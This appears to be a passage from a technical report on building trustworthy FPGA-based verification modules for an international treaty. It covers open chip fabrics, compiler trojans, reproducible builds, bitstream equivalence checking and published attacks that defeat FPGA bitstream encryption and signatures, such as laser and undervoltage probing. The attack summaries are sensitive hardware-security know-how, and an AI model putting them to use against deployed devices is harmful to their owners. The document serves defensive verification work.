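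Until early 2025, small customers mainly relied on Efabless, which ran the first open-source shared wafers. It then closed, reportedly because a grant it was counting on did not arrive (*Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble*, Hackster). One customer, the educational project Tiny Tapeout, reported in *Efabless shuts down* that it had one batch of chips awaiting packaging and another still in SkyWater's factory.

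Access recovered within months and no longer depends on one company. ChipFoundry (2025) bought Efabless's technology and patents and resumed the SkyWater runs, though these go ahead only if customers fill at least half the places. A new company, wafer.space, opened access to GlobalFoundries, and Tiny Tapeout has confirmed that its first chip made there works. SkyWater kept operating throughout, so a treaty organisation that ordered whole wafers directly would have been less exposed to Efabless's closure.

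The foundries' nationality is a bigger problem. SkyWater and GlobalFoundries are American, and IHP is in Germany, an American ally, so China would probably want a Chinese foundry to make at least some of the chips. The generators would not prevent this. Gonski and colleagues used them with TSMC, and Koch's list of FABulous users includes Fudan University in Shanghai as well as Stanford and New York University. But the Chinese foundry would have to show American inspectors its design kit so that they could check the gates and memories it supplies.

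#### The same fabric from different factories

The two states could order the same fabric from more than one foundry. Tiny Tapeout's catalogue already lists small FABulous FPGAs for all three open processes, with 128 lookup tables at SkyWater, 168 at IHP and 64 at GlobalFoundries. A related project, *fabulous fabrics*, automatically lays out identical arrays for all three processes.

If the arrays are identical, the same bitstream should work on each, provided the clock is slow enough for the slowest chip. AMD's and Pango's chips can't share a bitstream in this way. A mistake in the shared description would appear in every chip, but a trojan that one foundry added would not appear in the other's chips unless the two cooperated. Each foundry uses its own gates, so inspectors would have to check each layout separately.

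### How much logic fits

Greyhound's 784 cells can hold a complete small computer with a processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. Moser fitted two such designs, which used 720 and 754 cells and some of the memory and register tiles.

Hashing needs more lookup tables. One SHA-256 circuit might need 3,000 or more of the four-input kind used in Greyhound. The earlier estimate of 2,000 was for six-input tables, which store four times as many bits. Moser chose the smaller tables partly because they suit a 130-nanometre process.

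| Circuit | Approximate tables needed | Greyhound (784) | Largest SkyWater fabric in the gallery (1,620) | Platypus Z1015 (51,840) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small RISC-V computer | 720 to 754 | Fits, but nearly fills it | Fits | Fits |
| One SHA-256 circuit | 2,000 to 3,000 or more | Too small | Too small | Fits many times |
| Signature circuit | Several thousand | Too small | Too small | Fits |
| Hashing one direction of a 100-gigabit link | 100,000 or more | Too small | Too small | Too small |

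The states could have a larger fabric made at modest cost. A fabric of 5,000 cells would need 625 of Greyhound's logic tiles, each about 232 by 242 micrometres, for a total area of about 35 square millimetres. At IHP's prices, that area would cost between €53,000 and €98,000. This fabric could hold a hash circuit and a small processor, or perhaps a compact signature circuit. The chip would also need space for memory, pins and configuration circuits.

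A 130-nanometre fabric could not realistically hash all the traffic. At 50 MHz, a SHA-256 circuit that averages 8 bits per clock cycle processes 0.4 gigabits a second, so a 100-gigabit link would need 250 such circuits. Even if each used only 2,000 lookup tables, together they would cover about 3,500 square millimetres, several times the area of the largest chips foundries normally make. Two Platypus blocks might have enough lookup tables for one direction of traffic, if they ran fast enough, but the states would then have to inspect a 12-nanometre chip.

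### Inspection instead of secrecy

Both states can compare each gate of the finished chip with the open fabric's layout, as Puschner and colleagues did. They can also design the fabric without the look-alike gates that Dorschel and colleagues identified.

Chips made on older processes can be imaged much faster. Greyhound measures 18 square millimetres, so a microscope working at the speed of the 28-nanometre test would need 27 days to photograph it. But the same circuit takes up about 21 times as much area at 130 nanometres as at 28, so inspectors could use a lower magnification. If the imaging time falls in proportion, one chip would take about 30 hours, and ten microscopes could photograph 300 chips in under six weeks. That covers only the transistor layer. To check the wiring too, the laboratory would have to remove and photograph the metal layers one by one, perhaps on fewer chips.

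Both states also have to be sure the layout is the one they agreed on. Koch describes the FABulous process as deterministic and fully reproducible, so each state should be able to generate the same files on its own computers. Moser exported Greyhound's final layout with two different programs and compared the results, which would reveal an error or tampering that affected only one of the programs.

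An open design also discloses the chip's test access. EF_eFPGA's documentation lists the pins for its scan chain, a circuit for testing and debugging the chip. A similar circuit in a treaty chip could expose the signing key, but both states would know about it and could insist on disabling it after the factory tests. ProASIC3 customers learned of that chip's test access only when outside researchers found it.

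#### Why not make a fixed chip?

If inspectors can check every gate, the states could instead make an ASIC that contains only the signing circuit. It would be smaller and faster, and inspectors would have less to examine. But with an FPGA, the states could replace the signing method if someone broke it, without manufacturing and inspecting new chips. The foundry would also finish its work before the final logic existed, and the FPGA's repeated tiles are easier to check.

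Random placement adds very little protection on a fabric this small, because a design that uses 720 of Greyhound's 784 cells has a 92% chance of using any particular cell that the foundry altered. A larger fabric with spare cells would restore some of that protection.

#### What an open chip lacks

The most obvious loss is that the chips, like any special order, would no longer be hidden among large numbers of commercial ones. The states could choose a fabric that universities also order, but a few hundred student chips would provide little cover.

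Low prices partly make up for this. From a batch of 1,000 chips, the states could draw 300 to destroy and 100 to install, leaving 600 spares. Chips from one run are normally made with the same masks, so a change to the masks would appear on every chip. A foundry that wanted to alter only a few chips would need extra masks or a way to modify individual wafers.

The weak protection of the bitstream is more serious. Greyhound can load its bitstream from an ordinary memory chip without decrypting or authenticating it, so anyone who can replace the memory chip can change the circuit. The circuit running on the fabric can also make the chip replace it with one of 16 stored configurations. This feature is useful in a teaching chip, but a treaty chip should leave it out.

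The states could add a circuit that authenticates the bitstream, but its design would be fixed before manufacture, so the foundry could target it, and outside researchers would not have spent years attacking it. Greyhound's fabric also loses its contents when the power goes off, so the signing key would need separate storage.

Publishing the layout helps inspectors, but it would also show a host state that opened the module exactly where to look for the key, and large transistors are easier to examine. Sensors in the enclosure should therefore erase the key if anyone breaks in, for example by cutting power to the battery-backed memory that holds it.

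### An open chip for the signing key

If a module keeps its signing key in a small chip beside the commercial FPGA that handles the traffic, the small chip could be open. Both states could then examine it far more thoroughly than the commercial FPGA.

Even Greyhound might have enough logic if a processor on the fabric computed the signatures in software, but it would be slow. The smaller of Moser's two processor designs handles four bits at a time, so a 32-bit operation takes at least eight clock cycles. If a signature takes ten million instructions and each needs ten cycles, the chip would produce one signature every two seconds at 50 MHz.

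Signing in software could be fast enough, because the commercial FPGA could combine all the packet hashes from, say, ten seconds into one summary hash and send only that to the open chip. The inspecting state, which receives the individual hashes anyway, could recompute the summary and check the signature. The signing software would become part of the treaty logic, and both states would have to review it. They should run it on a processor built in the fabric rather than on Greyhound's fixed processor, because the foundry knows exactly where the fixed one is.

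Existing open chips are good enough to demonstrate this arrangement but not to protect a real key. A treaty version would need authenticated loading, secure key storage and full factory tests. Preferably, it would also have several thousand cells, so that a dedicated circuit could replace the software. SLAC waited three months for its 130-nanometre chips and six for its 28-nanometre ones. Moser submitted a second version of Greyhound, with 1,024 cells, five months after the first. At that pace, a state-funded team could probably try several versions within a few years. Until one of them withstands attacks by both states' laboratories, the key would be safer in a small commercial FPGA with tested key protection.

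## Compiling the agreed logic and checking the result

Whether the states buy an FPGA or make their own, they need software to turn the treaty logic into a bitstream. A malicious compiler could add a trojan to that file and compromise an otherwise trustworthy chip. The vendor's software therefore matters as much as its silicon. The software may be easier to compromise, because the vendor can change it with an ordinary update years after the chips leave the factory.

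Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, showed in a 1984 lecture that a compiler could insert a back door into the programs it compiles, including later versions of itself, without leaving any trace in their source code. Reading a compiler's source code is therefore not enough to show that it doesn't insert back doors.

### What a compiler could add at each step

| Step | What the compiler does | What a dishonest compiler could do |
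|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Translates the source code into lookup tables and flip-flops | Add a trigger, or change the bits stored in one table |
| Placement | Gives each cell a position on the chip | Put critical functions on cells that the vendor has altered |
| Routing | Connects the cells | Tap a wire that carries the key, or make a route so long that its signal arrives late |
| Bitstream generation | Writes all the settings into a file | Switch a fixed block to an undocumented mode, or leave test access open |

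*Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* (Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders, 2021) explains why a designer would struggle to notice such changes. Commercial design tools typically take up tens of gigabytes, and vendors publish neither the tools' source code nor the format of the bitstream. The vendor could make the changes, but so could malware that replaces part of the tools on the designer's computer, or someone who alters the finished file. The paper cites experiments in which researchers used the normal behaviour of FPGA tools to insert trojan triggers during compilation that nothing in the source code revealed.

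A compiler can weaken a treaty module even if no one has tampered with the compiler. Compilers remove redundant logic, and a second copy of a hash circuit is redundant by design. If the compiler merges the two copies, the circuit that compares them will never raise an alarm. Engineers can set AMD's Vivado to keep both copies, but they should then confirm that both are in the finished file.

### What a matching hash proves

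The simplest check is a reproducible build. Each state compiles the same source code on its own computers, and the two compare hashes of the resulting bitstreams. The US Department of Defense (DoD) describes the method in *FPGA Level of Assurance 3 Best Practices* (2023). A second team obtains the compiler separately, and a different administrator installs it. Both teams use the same source code, ready-made blocks, scripts and settings, and the same versions of the compiler and operating system. Each produces an uncompressed, unencrypted bitstream and saves the intermediate files. The bitstreams should match exactly, apart from header information such as the time of the build. If they don't, the intermediate files help the teams find where the difference began.

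A match is good evidence that neither delegation changed the source code, its copy of the compiler or the finished file. This evidence is stronger between rivals than within one organisation, because rival delegations are unlikely to conspire.

But if both states use the same closed compiler and the vendor has tampered with the official version, both will produce the same corrupted bitstream and their hashes will match. The DoD guidance treats tampering by someone at the vendor during the software's development as a separate threat. The only countermeasure it lists is to check that the bitstream is logically equivalent to the source code.

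The states can reduce the danger by using a compiler version that the vendor released before anyone wrote the treaty logic. Like a chip made early, it cannot contain a trojan designed for the exact circuit. But it could still contain one that recognises a standard hash function, and an old version may not support the chip the states have chosen.

### Extracting the circuit and comparing it with the source

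An equivalence check is meant to confirm both that the circuit works and that it does nothing else. In *The Integrity of FPGA Designs* (2012), Graf, Harper and Lerner defined a sound design as one that provides "the function described by the Designer and no other function". Their software, partly funded by DARPA, converted a bitstream into a netlist (a list of cells and their connections) and compared the netlist with the source code.

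An equivalence checker usually begins by matching the flip-flops, inputs and outputs of the two versions. It then tries to prove that the logic between them computes the same results for every possible input. If a compiler had replaced the XOR table 0110 with 0000, the checker would report that the versions differ when A is 0 and B is 1. Because it analyses the logic instead of running the chip, it can also find a 64-bit trigger that testers would never hit by trying inputs.

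Compilers restructure circuits for legitimate reasons, which makes the result difficult to check against the source code. Cahill and colleagues compiled a simple 32-bit counter, and the check failed because the compiler had removed one unnecessary flip-flop. When they compared bitstreams for Lattice's small iCE40 chips with the original source code, the checker confirmed only 12% of the bitstreams.

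They then synthesised each design with the open-source program Yosys before giving it to Lattice's software. They also switched to a checker made for FPGAs and compared each bitstream with the netlist from Yosys. All 17 designs now passed. The researchers made 20 small changes to each design, such as altering a table, crossing two wires or connecting an internal signal to an output. The method caught every change that affected what the circuit did.

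Unaltered designs took between 3 seconds and about 5 minutes to check, although the largest had only a few thousand lookup tables. Altered designs took much longer, up to five hours on average for one design, and a few checks were still running after more than a week. Treaty partners should therefore treat a check that does not finish as a failure. The method also increased the number of lookup tables by about 15%.

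#### A faster comparison

*Assuring Netlist-to-Bitstream Equivalence using Physical Netlist Generation and Structural Comparison* (McKendrick, Faulkner and Goeders, 2023) describes a program that avoids most of the delay by checking only the steps after synthesis. In these steps the compiler makes a limited range of changes, such as packing two small tables into one six-input cell, or swapping a table's inputs and rearranging the stored bits to match. The program makes the same changes to the netlist, so that the netlist should match the chip cell for cell. Other open-source tools convert the bitstream into a second netlist. The program then starts from the chip's pins, whose names are known, and matches cells and wires between the two netlists until it has paired everything or found a difference.

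The program relies on Vivado to report where it put each cell. A false report could make a good bitstream fail, but it should not make a bad one pass, because the program's changes never alter what the circuit does.

The researchers tested 55 designs on an AMD Artix-7 and confirmed 42. The other 13 failed because of faults or missing features in the tools that read the netlists and bitstreams. The researchers also made 100 random changes to each of the 42 extracted netlists, and the program detected all 4,200. It processed a hash circuit with 1,000 tables in 5 seconds and the largest design, with 13,164 tables, in about four minutes, even though it is written in Python, a slow language for this kind of work.

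| Study | Chip | What it compares | Largest design | Time for an unaltered design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cahill and colleagues | Lattice iCE40 | Logic of the bitstream and the Yosys netlist | About 4,000 tables | 3 seconds to 5 minutes |
| McKendrick and colleagues | AMD Artix-7 | Every cell and connection after synthesis | 13,164 tables | Under 1 second to 4 minutes |

Neither method proves that the synthesized netlist faithfully implements the source code. The states would have to trust Yosys or check its netlist against the source code with another tool.

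#### Commercial checkers

*Securing Custom Computing Devices* (Graf, 2025) presents two commercial tools as a complete check from source code to bitstream. According to Siemens, its Questa Equivalent FPGA compares the source code with the netlist after synthesis and again after placement and routing. PV-Bit, from the American company Graf Research, compares the placed-and-routed netlist with the bitstream.

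Graf Research's *User-driven verification of FPGA bitstreams* explains that PV-Bit draws on the company's relationships with FPGA vendors and does not require customers to reverse-engineer the bitstream. That suits vendors who want to keep their formats secret. But China would have to trust one closed American program to check the output of another, so it would probably insist on also running its own checker.

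### What a bitstream reader can miss

Independent checkers need to know what each bit of the bitstream does. The open-source Project X-Ray works this out for AMD's 7-series chips by compiling designs with different features in AMD's Vivado software and seeing which bits change. This reveals only the features that someone has tried, so it may miss settings that Vivado never normally uses.

The tools that McKendrick and colleagues used can read lookup tables, flip-flops, clock generators and some memory blocks, but not arithmetic blocks. The researchers do not list transceivers, which the gateway needs, among the supported parts. Larger designs were more likely to contain something the tools could not read.

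A bitstream also sets the cells that the design does not use. A malicious compiler could use them to build a circuit unconnected to the inputs or outputs, such as an oscillator that draws extra power. McKendrick and colleagues' program does not look for such circuits, although other tools do. The states could require every unused cell and switch to have a fixed, harmless setting, which would be easy to check.

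Comparing the logic of two circuits also can't reveal timing faults, such as a route so long that its signal sometimes arrives late. A dishonest compiler could leave one path in the hash comparison barely fast enough, and the host could later make it fail by lowering the supply voltage. The states should therefore calculate the delay of every path themselves and require a generous margin. This requires delay figures measured on their own chips, since the vendor's figures come from the same company as the compiler.

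#### Undocumented settings in fixed blocks

Chip vendors leave some functions out of their manuals. These may be factory tests, features for a future model or functions they disabled because of a fault. *Bitstream Assurance Checking Engine for Undocumented Functionality (BRACE)* (Schmidt, Wilford and colleagues, 2022) notes that vendors mostly prevent forbidden settings in the compiler and seldom in the silicon. A dishonest compiler could therefore use those settings.

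BRACE compares the settings of each fixed block with a database and reports any that the manuals do not describe. The check takes seconds to minutes and needs no human analyst. The states can forbid all undocumented settings, so a treaty checker would not have to know what each one does.

Some blocks also accept new settings while the chip is running, so data passing through it could activate a hidden function. BRACE adds a small circuit around such a block to filter out forbidden commands and raise an alarm. In 2022 the project was still developing the tool, and only for Xilinx chips.

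Vendors could remove much of this uncertainty by disclosing their bitstream formats. If a treaty already requires them to disclose layouts and test commands, the states could add the formats to that requirement. Each state could then test the documentation by using it to read thousands of bitstreams.

### Open compilers and the chips they support

Yosys and nextpnr, the open-source programs that compile designs for Greyhound, also support some commercial chips. *Yosys+nextpnr* (Shah, Hung and colleagues, 2019) introduced the combination for two families of Lattice chips: the iCE40, with up to 8,000 logic elements, and the ECP5, with up to 85,000. In an iCE40 example in the nextpnr instructions, three commands compile a design from source code to a bitstream.

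Support has since spread to other families, including one from China:

| Chips | Vendor's country | Open-source support |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice iCE40, ECP5 and Nexus | United States | Source code to bitstream |
| AMD 7-series | United States | Source code to bitstream through a separate version of nextpnr, but not for every fixed block |
| Gowin LittleBee | China | Source code to bitstream, using formats documented by Project Apicula |
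| Anlogic EG4 | China | Synthesis in Yosys; the tools for later steps are immature |
| AMD Kintex UltraScale+, Pango Titan-3, Fudan's large chips | Both | No mature open route to a bitstream |

The states could therefore use open tools for a small Lattice or Gowin chip that holds the signing key. They would still need the vendor's software for the large chip that hashes the traffic, but they could synthesise the design with Yosys and use the vendor's tools only for placement and routing, as Cahill and colleagues did.

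Open tools can also give reproducible results. Mender's *Building and packaging FPGA bitstreams for the Zynq-7000 (without Vivado!)* describes an open toolchain for an AMD chip that combines processors with 7-series fabric. Rebuilding the same source code with the same tool versions gives an identical file.

Each state can also compile these tools from source code. Reproducible Builds' *fpga-icestorm* page records a successful reproducibility test in October 2025 of the Debian package that contains the iCE40 bitstream tools. Reproducibility is not automatic, though. Reproducible Builds' *Notes for nextpnr* describe an older version whose compiled program depended on the name of the folder where it was built.

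Thompson's attack remains possible, because another compiler has to translate Yosys and nextpnr into programs that can run. The states could each use an unrelated compiler for this step. The two compiled copies of Yosys would then differ, but they should still produce the same netlist from the same source code. A back door would have to be in both compilers and change the netlist in exactly the same way to escape notice.

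### A procedure for two delegations

Two delegations could combine these checks as follows:

1. **Freeze the source.** Both sign a hash of the source code, ready-made blocks, build scripts and settings.
2. **Fix the tools.** They agree on exact versions of the compiler and operating system. Each obtains its own copy, and they compare hashes of the installation files.
3. **Synthesise once.** Each produces a netlist, compares it with the other's and checks it against the source code. Both confirm that the duplicate circuits are still there.
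4. **Draw the placement seeds.** Once the chips are in joint custody, the delegations generate a random number by commit-and-reveal. Hashing this number with each chip's serial number gives a separate seed for every chip.
5. **Build separately.** Each compiles all the bitstreams on its own computers, without encryption or compression, and they compare hashes.
6. **Extract and check.** Each reads the circuits back from the bitstreams with its own tools and compares them with the agreed netlist. Each also checks timing, unused cells and undocumented settings.
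7. **Sign.** Both sign a list that pairs every chip's serial number with the hash of its bitstream.

The rules should cover failed builds, because some seeds will produce a layout that is too slow. Neither delegation should be free to reject layouts as it likes, so a failed build should lead automatically to the next seed in a fixed sequence, with both delegations confirming the failure.

They should also test that the compiler uses the seed. nextpnr's developers corrected a fault in its seed handling after version 0.7. A simple test is to compile the design with several hundred seeds and check whether the critical cells move around the chip as they should.

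The final signatures let a technician confirm that a file is the one approved for a particular chip. The chip must also authenticate the file when loading it.

### Checking hundreds of different layouts

Fresh placement for each chip protects against tampering with particular cells, but it gives the delegations many more bitstreams to check. If 100 modules each contain two large FPGAs, one for each direction of traffic, there are 200 bitstreams to check instead of two.

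Chips that do the same job have the same source code and netlist, so the delegations need to compare the two only once, and that comparison is most of the difficult work. They repeat only the later comparison between netlist and bitstream, which McKendrick and colleagues automated.

In the worst case, the time for that comparison grows with the square of the design's size. A circuit with 200,000 tables is about 15 times as large as the largest one tested, so it would take about 230 times as long, or 15 hours. Checking 200 bitstreams would take about 3,000 computer-hours, or two and a half days on 50 computers. If each compilation takes six hours, producing the bitstreams would take the same computers another day. A state could easily do both, provided that someone first extends the tools to the chosen chip.

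Engineers would need to investigate only the failures. Most missing features in the tools would show up in the first few bitstreams, and correcting each one would fix it for the rest. But Vivado makes some changes only rarely, perhaps when the wiring in one area is crowded, so a few layouts may fail for harmless reasons. If 1% of the layouts failed this way, the engineers would have two cases to examine.

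None of these comparisons would catch a closed compiler that builds the right circuit but deliberately places critical functions on cells the vendor has altered. To prevent this, the delegations could choose the positions of the critical cells themselves. A short open-source program would turn each chip's seed into a list of positions, and Vivado can follow such a list. The delegations would read the positions back from the bitstream and compare them with the list. The vendor's compiler would still choose the wiring, so it could still route signals through wires or switches the vendor has altered.

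## Loading the configuration and trusting the circuits that load it

Once both delegations have signed a bitstream, the chip has to load exactly that file. An SRAM-based FPGA reloads it at every start, in a building that the host state controls. The configuration circuits handle nearly all of the loading. The unseen-design argument does not cover them, because the vendor and the foundry knew what they were for.

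### From power-on to a running circuit

Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *JustSTART*, describe the loading process on AMD's UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips, which include the KU15P. They inferred some of it by experiment, since AMD publishes little about these circuits. On a chip that requires both a signature and encryption, the sequence is roughly this:

| Step | What happens | What a tampered circuit could do |
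|---|---|---|
| Fetch | The chip reads the file from a memory chip on the board, or another device sends it | Accept a file through a port that should be closed |
| Check the signature | The chip compares the signer's public key with a hash burned into its fuses, then uses the key to check the signature | Also accept files signed with a second key |
| Decrypt | The chip decrypts the file with a key from its fuses or from battery-backed memory | Leak the key |
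| Write | The chip copies the settings into the cells and switches | Change some settings on the way |
| Start | The chip releases the finished circuit and signals that it is ready | Start despite a failed check |

All five steps run in fixed silicon, which random placement cannot move. The buyer supplies only the file, the keys and the memory chip.

The file is a series of commands, most of which write a value to one of the chip's configuration registers. The addressing scheme allows for 32 registers, but AMD documents only 20. Ender and colleagues found that certain values in one undocumented register froze the chip until someone switched the power off and on. Other values made the chip erase a stored decryption key at the next restart. Nothing suggests that AMD meant any harm, but an outsider still has to find out a lot about the chip by trial.

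A vendor that also writes the compiler could hide a signal in the bitstream and build the configuration circuits to respond to it. The delegations can remove the most obvious hiding place by requiring a fixed setting for every unused cell, but the compiler could still encode a short message in its choice of wiring.

### What researchers have broken

*FPGA Bitstream Security* (Duncan, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) traces the protection of bitstreams back to 1997, when Xilinx advised customers to load their chips at a secure site and keep them powered by a battery. Xilinx added encryption in 2001 and a check for altered bitstreams in 2009.

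The 7-series had both protections, but Ender, Moradi and Paar (2020) showed in *The Unpatchable Silicon* that both could be defeated. Anyone who could reach a configuration port could recover the complete design and produce altered files that the chip would accept. The attack needed no special equipment, and recovering the design from one Kintex-7 model took 3 hours and 42 minutes. They told Xilinx on 24 September 2019, and the company confirmed the next day that it could not repair the flaw without changing the silicon. At the time, the 7-series brought in about 35% of Xilinx's revenue.

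The underlying mistake was that the chip acted on commands in the file before it finished checking the file. In their conference slides, Ender, Moradi and Paar recommend validating the bitstream before using it, and say that newer chip families do this.

The newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ families have a different flaw. Their chips can require an RSA signature, encryption or both. *JustSTART* describes a way to load a file without a valid signature, found by sending the chips large numbers of slightly altered files. AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) confirms that chips which require RSA signatures but not encryption will accept arbitrary bitstreams. This flaw, too, is in the silicon. Only chips that enforce both signatures and encryption resist this attack as well as the earlier kind of attack on encryption, as *A Cautionary Note on Protecting Xilinx’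 UltraScale(+) Bitstream Encryption and Authentication Engine* (Ender, Leander and colleagues, 2022) had already pointed out.

Treaty partners would naturally choose the vulnerable setting, signing without encryption, because both states know the treaty logic and have no reason to encrypt it. Drimer (2008), in *Volatile FPGA design security*, recommended this setting for voting machines, whose design should also be open to audit. To protect the signature check on an UltraScale+ chip, the states would have to encrypt the file even though everybody can already read it. The protection would then depend on an encryption key, and the states would have to agree on who holds it as well as who holds the signing keys.

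#### Altering a finished file

An attacker who breaks the bitstream protection can then change the compiled circuit without much difficulty. Puschner, Becker and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Patching FPGAs* on OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, compiled for a 7-series FPGA. They assumed that the attacker had already got past the protection. Their tools placed extra circuits in unused cells and connected them to the existing wires, without recompiling the original design.

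They made four modifications. One leaked an encryption key, and another replaced the key with one the attacker knew. The automated steps took between 83 seconds and about eight minutes. This version of OpenTitan has 51,756 lookup tables, and the modifications added between 34 and 412. The largest modification changed about 4 kilobytes of a 9.3-megabyte file.

The researchers advise using FPGAs as a basis for trust only where manipulation of the bitstream "can be reliably excluded". A treaty module would be an easier target than most, because an attacker could learn from the published source code which wires carry the hashes and the key. The researchers suggest filling the unused cells with dummy circuits, so that an attacker has nowhere to put a trojan. Setting all unused cells to a fixed, harmless value instead would make the delegations' own checks simpler, and is probably the better choice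 for a file that both delegations inspect.

### Advisories from 2025 and 2026

AMD has published several warnings since then, mostly about attackers who have the chip in their hands.

In the *Chypnosis* study, researchers lowered the supply voltage of an AMD 7-series chip too quickly for its sensors to respond, then used a laser to read the stored data. The logic stopped but the memory kept its contents, so an attacker could take as long as necessary to read them. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* (2025) lists the Kintex-7 and Artix-7 as affected. As of its December 2025 update, AMD was still investigating the UltraScale+ and Versal families. The researchers found that a clock monitor in the loaded logic prevents the attack by clearing the data when the clock stops. AMD believes this can work but has not confirmed it. Treaty logic could easily include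 such a monitor.

Two advisories from 2026 describe optical leaks from the configuration circuits. Many FPGAs repeatedly read their own configuration to detect bits that radiation has flipped. Seifert, Paar and colleagues (*Leakback CRC*, 2026) observed this check optically on a 7-series chip and recovered the whole design, even though the configuration file was encrypted. They could not recover data that changes while the circuit runs, because the check skips it. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026) describes a similar leak from the port that a running design can use to reconfigure parts of its own chip.

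AMD considers both attacks outside the threat model for these chips. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) recommends good physical security, and the later advisory also suggests enclosures that respond to tampering. Treaty partners cannot dismiss the attacks as easily, because the host has the module in its building for years and can afford the equipment. But the host would only get a design that both states have already published. The leak is serious only if the bitstream contains a secret, so the states should never put the signing key in it.

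Some recent chips load their configuration with the help of software. AMD's *Versal™ Adaptive SoC*, another advisory, reports that the loading firmware on Versal chips did not check whether a processor was allowed to use the memory specified in its request. AMD corrected a similar fault in its Zynq UltraScale+ chips with a firmware update, according to its *Zynq™ UltraScale+™ SoC Overwriting Protected Memory Regions Through PMU Firmware*. Vendors can repair firmware in chips they have already sold, which they could not do for the 7-series, but the states would have to review the firmware and control who can replace it.

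#### Testing the fixed circuits

A state laboratory could repeat the *JustSTART* tests on a larger scale. Ender and colleagues could try about two million files a day on one UltraScale+ chip. At that rate, trying every value of a single 32-bit register would take 2,048 days. Their cluster of 7-series chips handled 16 times as many files a day, so it would take 128 days. They expect a faster port could speed up the tests by up to 66 times.

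Such tests are good at finding mistakes, but they would miss a deliberate back door that responds only to a particular 128-bit value. The laboratories would therefore also need to examine the circuits under a microscope.

### Ways to rely less on the configuration circuits

The states can also arrange the loading so that less depends on these circuits. They have five main options:

| Method | What the states have to trust | What failure would look like |
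|---|---|---|
| Load once and keep the power on | The circuits that write the cells, then the enclosure and the power supply | A blank module after a power cut |
| Use a one-time programmable chip | The chip and the machine that programs it | An error in the logic that nobody can correct |
| Read the configuration back | The circuits that read the cells | A perfect match from an altered chip |
| Have the logic attest to itself | The loaded logic and the port it reads through | A correct answer from an altered design |
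| Load from the other state's device | The maker of the loader, and the circuits that write the cells | The wrong file, or a module that will not start |

#### Loading once under joint observation

Xilinx's advice from 1997 suits a treaty well. Both delegations would bring the file to the module, compare its hash with the signed list, watch a technician load it and seal the ports. Because people would have checked the file, the chip would not need signature verification or decryption, both of which researchers have broken.

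The disadvantage is that a power cut erases the circuit. If the module's main FPGA draws 20 watts, a battery that lasts a day must hold about half a kilowatt-hour, which is feasible but bulky. If each of 100 modules still lost power once every two years despite the battery, the delegations would have to make about 50 joint visits a year to reload the circuits. A host that wanted a gap in the records could cause a power cut and call it an accident, so the treaty should specify what happens to the data centre's work until the module is running again.

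Radiation also occasionally flips configuration bits, and a module that never reloads accumulates the errors. Drimer notes that even a full design uses at most a tenth of the configuration, so failures should be at least ten times rarer than flips. Spacecraft designers correct the errors by regularly rewriting the configuration from a stored copy. A treaty module could do the same, but the circuits that write the configuration would then have to stay active, and the stored copy would need protection.

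#### One-time programmable chips

An antifuse chip is loaded once and keeps its circuit when the power is cut. It doesn't use the configuration file after that, so altering the file has no effect on the circuit. The host could still replace the whole chip, so the seals remain necessary.

According to Duncan and colleagues, chips that keep their configuration permanently are slower and hold less logic than SRAM devices. An antifuse chip could still compare the outputs of two larger chips and raise an alarm if they differ. This function is simple enough that the states could test it thoroughly before making it permanent.

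Flash-based chips such as Microchip's PolarFire also don't need to reload their configuration at every start, and they can hold larger designs. But the circuits that write the configuration still work after installation, and one flash-based chip, the ProASIC3, had an access route despite documentation that it had none.

#### Reading the configuration back

Many FPGAs can send out a copy of their current configuration, a function called readback. *GRACIDIT* (2026), a study of routing delays on AMD chips, used readback to confirm that the chip had loaded its configuration file, or bitstream, correctly. The researchers compared the copy with the original file, leaving out positions that should not be compared, such as memory that changes during operation. AMD's software marks these positions in a mask that it produces along with the bitstream.

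The delegations could do this at installation and at each later inspection. They should work out the mask themselves, because a dishonest compiler could mark the bits it had changed as ones to ignore. They would also need a rule for small differences, which radiation can cause. The smallest modification in *Patching FPGAs* changed 4,700 bits, far more than a stray particle would, but changing one or two bits can be enough to disable a comparison. Inspectors should therefore look up what each changed bit controls before they attribute the change to radiation.

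Not every chip supports readback. Drimer wrote in 2008 that Altera's devices lacked it, although *FERIVer* (2025), a paper on testing processors, lists it as a feature of the later Stratix 10. On AMD chips, encryption blocks readback through the external ports. States that enforce encryption on an UltraScale+ chip to protect its signature check therefore cannot use external readback to check the loaded configuration.

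They could get around part of the problem by loading an unencrypted file, reading it back, and only then burning the fuses that enforce encryption. This would confirm that the chip can load the design correctly, but it would not rule out a trojan that activates when the fuses are burned.

The same company designs the circuits that write the cells and the circuits that read them. To hide a change to one lookup table, a trojan would only need to store that table's original 64 bits and return them when the table is read. To catch such a trojan, inspectors need to examine the cells without relying on the read circuits.

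Krachenfels, Seifert and Tajik (2023), in *Trojan awakener*, did this by comparing a laser image of the chip with one from a chip they knew to be sound, using the same kind of imaging as the later *Chypnosis* study. They detected changes as small as one lookup table on SRAM-based chips at 28 and 20 nanometres and on a flash-based chip at 28 nanometres. The KU15P has smaller features, at 16 nanometres. Fresh placement also complicates the method, because every chip would need its own reference image. If the delegations took that image after a tampered circuit had loaded the file, the reference would contain the same change. The delegations would therefore have to work out from the bitstream what the image should show, at least for the critical cells.

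#### Why readback can leak secrets

A readback can include the contents of lookup tables, flip-flops and memory blocks at that moment, as well as the agreed circuit. A readback made while the module is processing traffic may therefore show the inspecting state some of the host's prompts, and a host that can request a readback may find the signing key in it. A trojan could easily hide a 256-bit key among the bits that the comparison ignores, because a 9.3-megabyte readback has room for about 300,000 such keys.

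The mask does not prevent this, because inspectors normally apply it after the data have left the chip. The states should instead stop the traffic, clear the memories and remove the key before reading anything. They could compare the files on a computer that stays in the room and reports only whether they match and, if not, where they differ. Between inspections, the port should stay disconnected inside the sealed enclosure.

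*Leakback CRC* shows that a check can leak the data it reads even if its results never leave the chip. The attack required access to the bare silicon and a laser, and it recovered only the fixed design. An external readback port would reveal much more to someone with ordinary equipment.

#### Letting the logic attest to itself

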